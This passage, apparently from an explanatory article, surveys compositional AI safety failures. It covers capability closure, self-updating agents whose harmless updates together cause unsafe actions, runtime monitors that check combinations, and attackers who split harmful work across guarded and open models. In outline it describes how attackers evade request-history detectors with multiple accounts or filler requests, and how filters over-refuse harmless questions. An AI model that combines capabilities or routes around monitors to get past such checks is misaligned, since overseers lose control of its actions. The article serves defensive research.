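A language model did the scoring. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. A higher score therefore doesn't mean the instructions would work.

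The safeguards helped somewhat. In a separate comparison, training on harmful answers closed 51% of the gap, while training on harmless answers closed 34%.

### An example with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to its simplest form. One agent has capability a, another has capability b, and capability c is forbidden. There is one rule:

a and b together give c.

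The closure of a set of capabilities, cl, is everything that someone who starts with the set can obtain by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here

cl({a}) = {a}, cl({b}) = {b}, cl({a, b}) = {a, b, c}.

The two agents are safe separately but unsafe together. Companies guard against the same risk by not letting one employee both register suppliers and approve payments, since that person could invent a supplier and pay themselves.

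An auditor who checks capabilities one at a time will find nothing wrong with a or b, however thorough the tests are. The auditor could forbid a entirely, but that would also rule out its harmless uses.

The failure needs a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, each new capability would trace back through a chain to a single starting capability, and the agent that had that one could have obtained the new one alone. For any two agents with capability sets A and B, we would then have

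cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B),

so two safe agents would always be safe together.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. The same thing happens with Horn clauses, a kind of if-then rule that logicians have studied for decades, and security engineers have long known that attackers can combine privileges. Spera claims that the application to AI agents is new. Spera works for Minerva CQ, a company, and says that a provisional patent protects the methods. This is a reason for some caution about how useful the wider framework is, but it doesn't affect the three-capability proof, which anyone can check in a minute.

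Spera found that 43% of the records in two collections of multi-tool agent records contained a step with more than one prerequisite. Rules with several prerequisites are therefore common, but the figure doesn't measure how many lead to anything dangerous.

### What an auditor can compute

Checking one team of agents is easy if the auditor knows the rules. For each rule, a program counts the preconditions that the team still lacks. It lowers the count whenever the team gains one, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. The running time is proportional to the total length of the rules.

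There can be too many dangerous combinations to list. Suppose a forbidden result requires 20 steps, and either of two capabilities is enough for each step. That makes only 40 capabilities and 41 rules, but an attacker can choose one capability per step in 2²⁰ ways, which gives more than a million combinations in which every capability is needed. Spera proposes computing the list of such combinations once and checking each new team against it. When the list is this long, running the program on the team directly would be much faster.

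The paper also states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal dangerous combination is coNP-complete, which would almost certainly rule out a fast method. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's own program can be used to decide it quickly. An auditor can run the program on the whole set to confirm the danger, then once more with each capability left out in turn, which takes eleven runs for a set of ten capabilities.

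The bigger obstacle is that nobody has a complete list of rules. Real capabilities are also matters of degree. Llama 2's success rate with flawed code, for example, rose from 2% to 43% when it had help. In Spera's model, adding a capability can never make a set safer, so an auditor couldn't represent a safety filter as another capability and would have to remove or change rules instead.

### Agents that update themselves

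Combinations of safe parts can also be dangerous without an attacker. Some agents improve themselves by rewriting the software around the language model, such as its memory, prompts and tools, while the model's weights stay the same. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example. One update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and another adds a bank account to the records that this group may use. Each update is harmless by itself, but together they give Bob access to the account.

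The researchers generated updates with published self-improvement methods and tested them in pairs in an agent running on Qwen3-32B. They ran each task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. A case was eligible only if the first three runs were safe and neither update alone stopped the agent from doing its job. It counted as a failure if the agent did something unsafe with both updates and the record of the run showed that the combination was responsible.

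Pairs of updates failed in 22 of 157 eligible cases on AgentDojo, 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. Another 18 failures, 15 of them on AgentDojo, needed three updates at once. Each individual update and each pair was safe in those cases, so testing all the pairs would have missed the failures.

None of the updates was adversarial. The study shows that such combinations exist, but not how often an attacker could find one, and its rates don't estimate how common they are in real products. The 157 AgentDojo cases all came from variants of one banking task, and every pair included the same new tool. On Agent Security Bench, the researchers picked tools because they could do something consequential. They don't report repeating the runs, and since language models don't always act the same way twice, chance might explain a few of the failures.

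*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attacker who leads an agent to collect harmless experiences that weaken its safety when it uses them together. According to *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), experience from only harmless tasks can make an agent less safe even without such a combination, because it teaches the agent to act rather than hold back.

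### Checking combinations as they become active

An operator could test every combination before accepting an update, but the number grows quickly. If an agent has n items each in its memory, prompts and tools, the number of ways to combine items of different kinds is

3n² + n³.

That is 1,300 for n = 10 and about a million for n = 100. Months may also pass before a task uses two updates together, so a test at the time of the update could easily miss the problem.

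Zhang and colleagues' monitor keeps a list of groups of items that might interact. When an update arrives, it proposes new groups based on related past interactions, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which items are influencing the current action. Once every item in a listed group is influencing the action, a safety checker examines it before it takes effect.

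With the monitor, the pairwise failures fell from 22 to 2, from 2 to 0 and from 19 to 1. Checking every action left one failure in total. The monitor checked 20% to 34% of the actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking them all. The agent completed 55% to 63% of its tasks with the monitor, slightly more than when every action was checked. Zhang and colleagues don't give the completion rate without any safety mechanism, so it is unclear how much the monitor reduces the agent's usefulness.

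The checker applied the same safety criterion that the benchmark used to count failures, so the results mostly test whether the monitor calls the checker at the right moments. In a real product, the checker would also have to recognise harm that nobody had defined in advance, and the monitor would miss any dangerous group that wasn't on its list. The researchers didn't test it against an attacker.

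*Unsafe Only in Combination* describes a similar safeguard for agents that use tools. The safeguard changes tool calls that would complete an unsafe combination. One combination the paper treats as especially risky is untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. The safeguard cut the attack success rate from 27% to 1.2% on agent-security benchmarks.

### Models that the developer can't see

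Both safeguards depend on one operator being able to see all the parts, which no developer can do when an attacker combines models. The weaker model may run on the attacker's own computer, and the developer of the capable model receives only the harmless requests.

Brown and colleagues tried to detect such attackers from their request history. Their detector keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests and judges them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one from 71% to 86%. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless requests. The method also requires the provider to trace all the requests to one person, but Kothamasu and colleagues point out that attackers can use several accounts or different companies' models.

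Tracking users can't help once an open model has learned from a guarded model's answers, because the attacker no longer needs the guarded one. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that developers vet users before giving them access to advanced scientific abilities. They also suggest that developers of open models test how much their models could gain from such training before releasing them, allowing for more capable guarded models in the future. They consider neither measure perfect.

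Even a thorough test of a model goes out of date as other models are released. If there are already 100 models, the next release creates 100 new pairs, and any of those pairings could make the older model more dangerous, even though that model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep retesting a model for as long as it is in use.

Developers could instead refuse more of the harmless pieces, but that would hurt ordinary users. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a demonstration system whose filters blocked 99.9% of their harmless questions about making chemicals. They still collected enough permitted answers to close 49% of the gap, about as much as with an unfiltered model.
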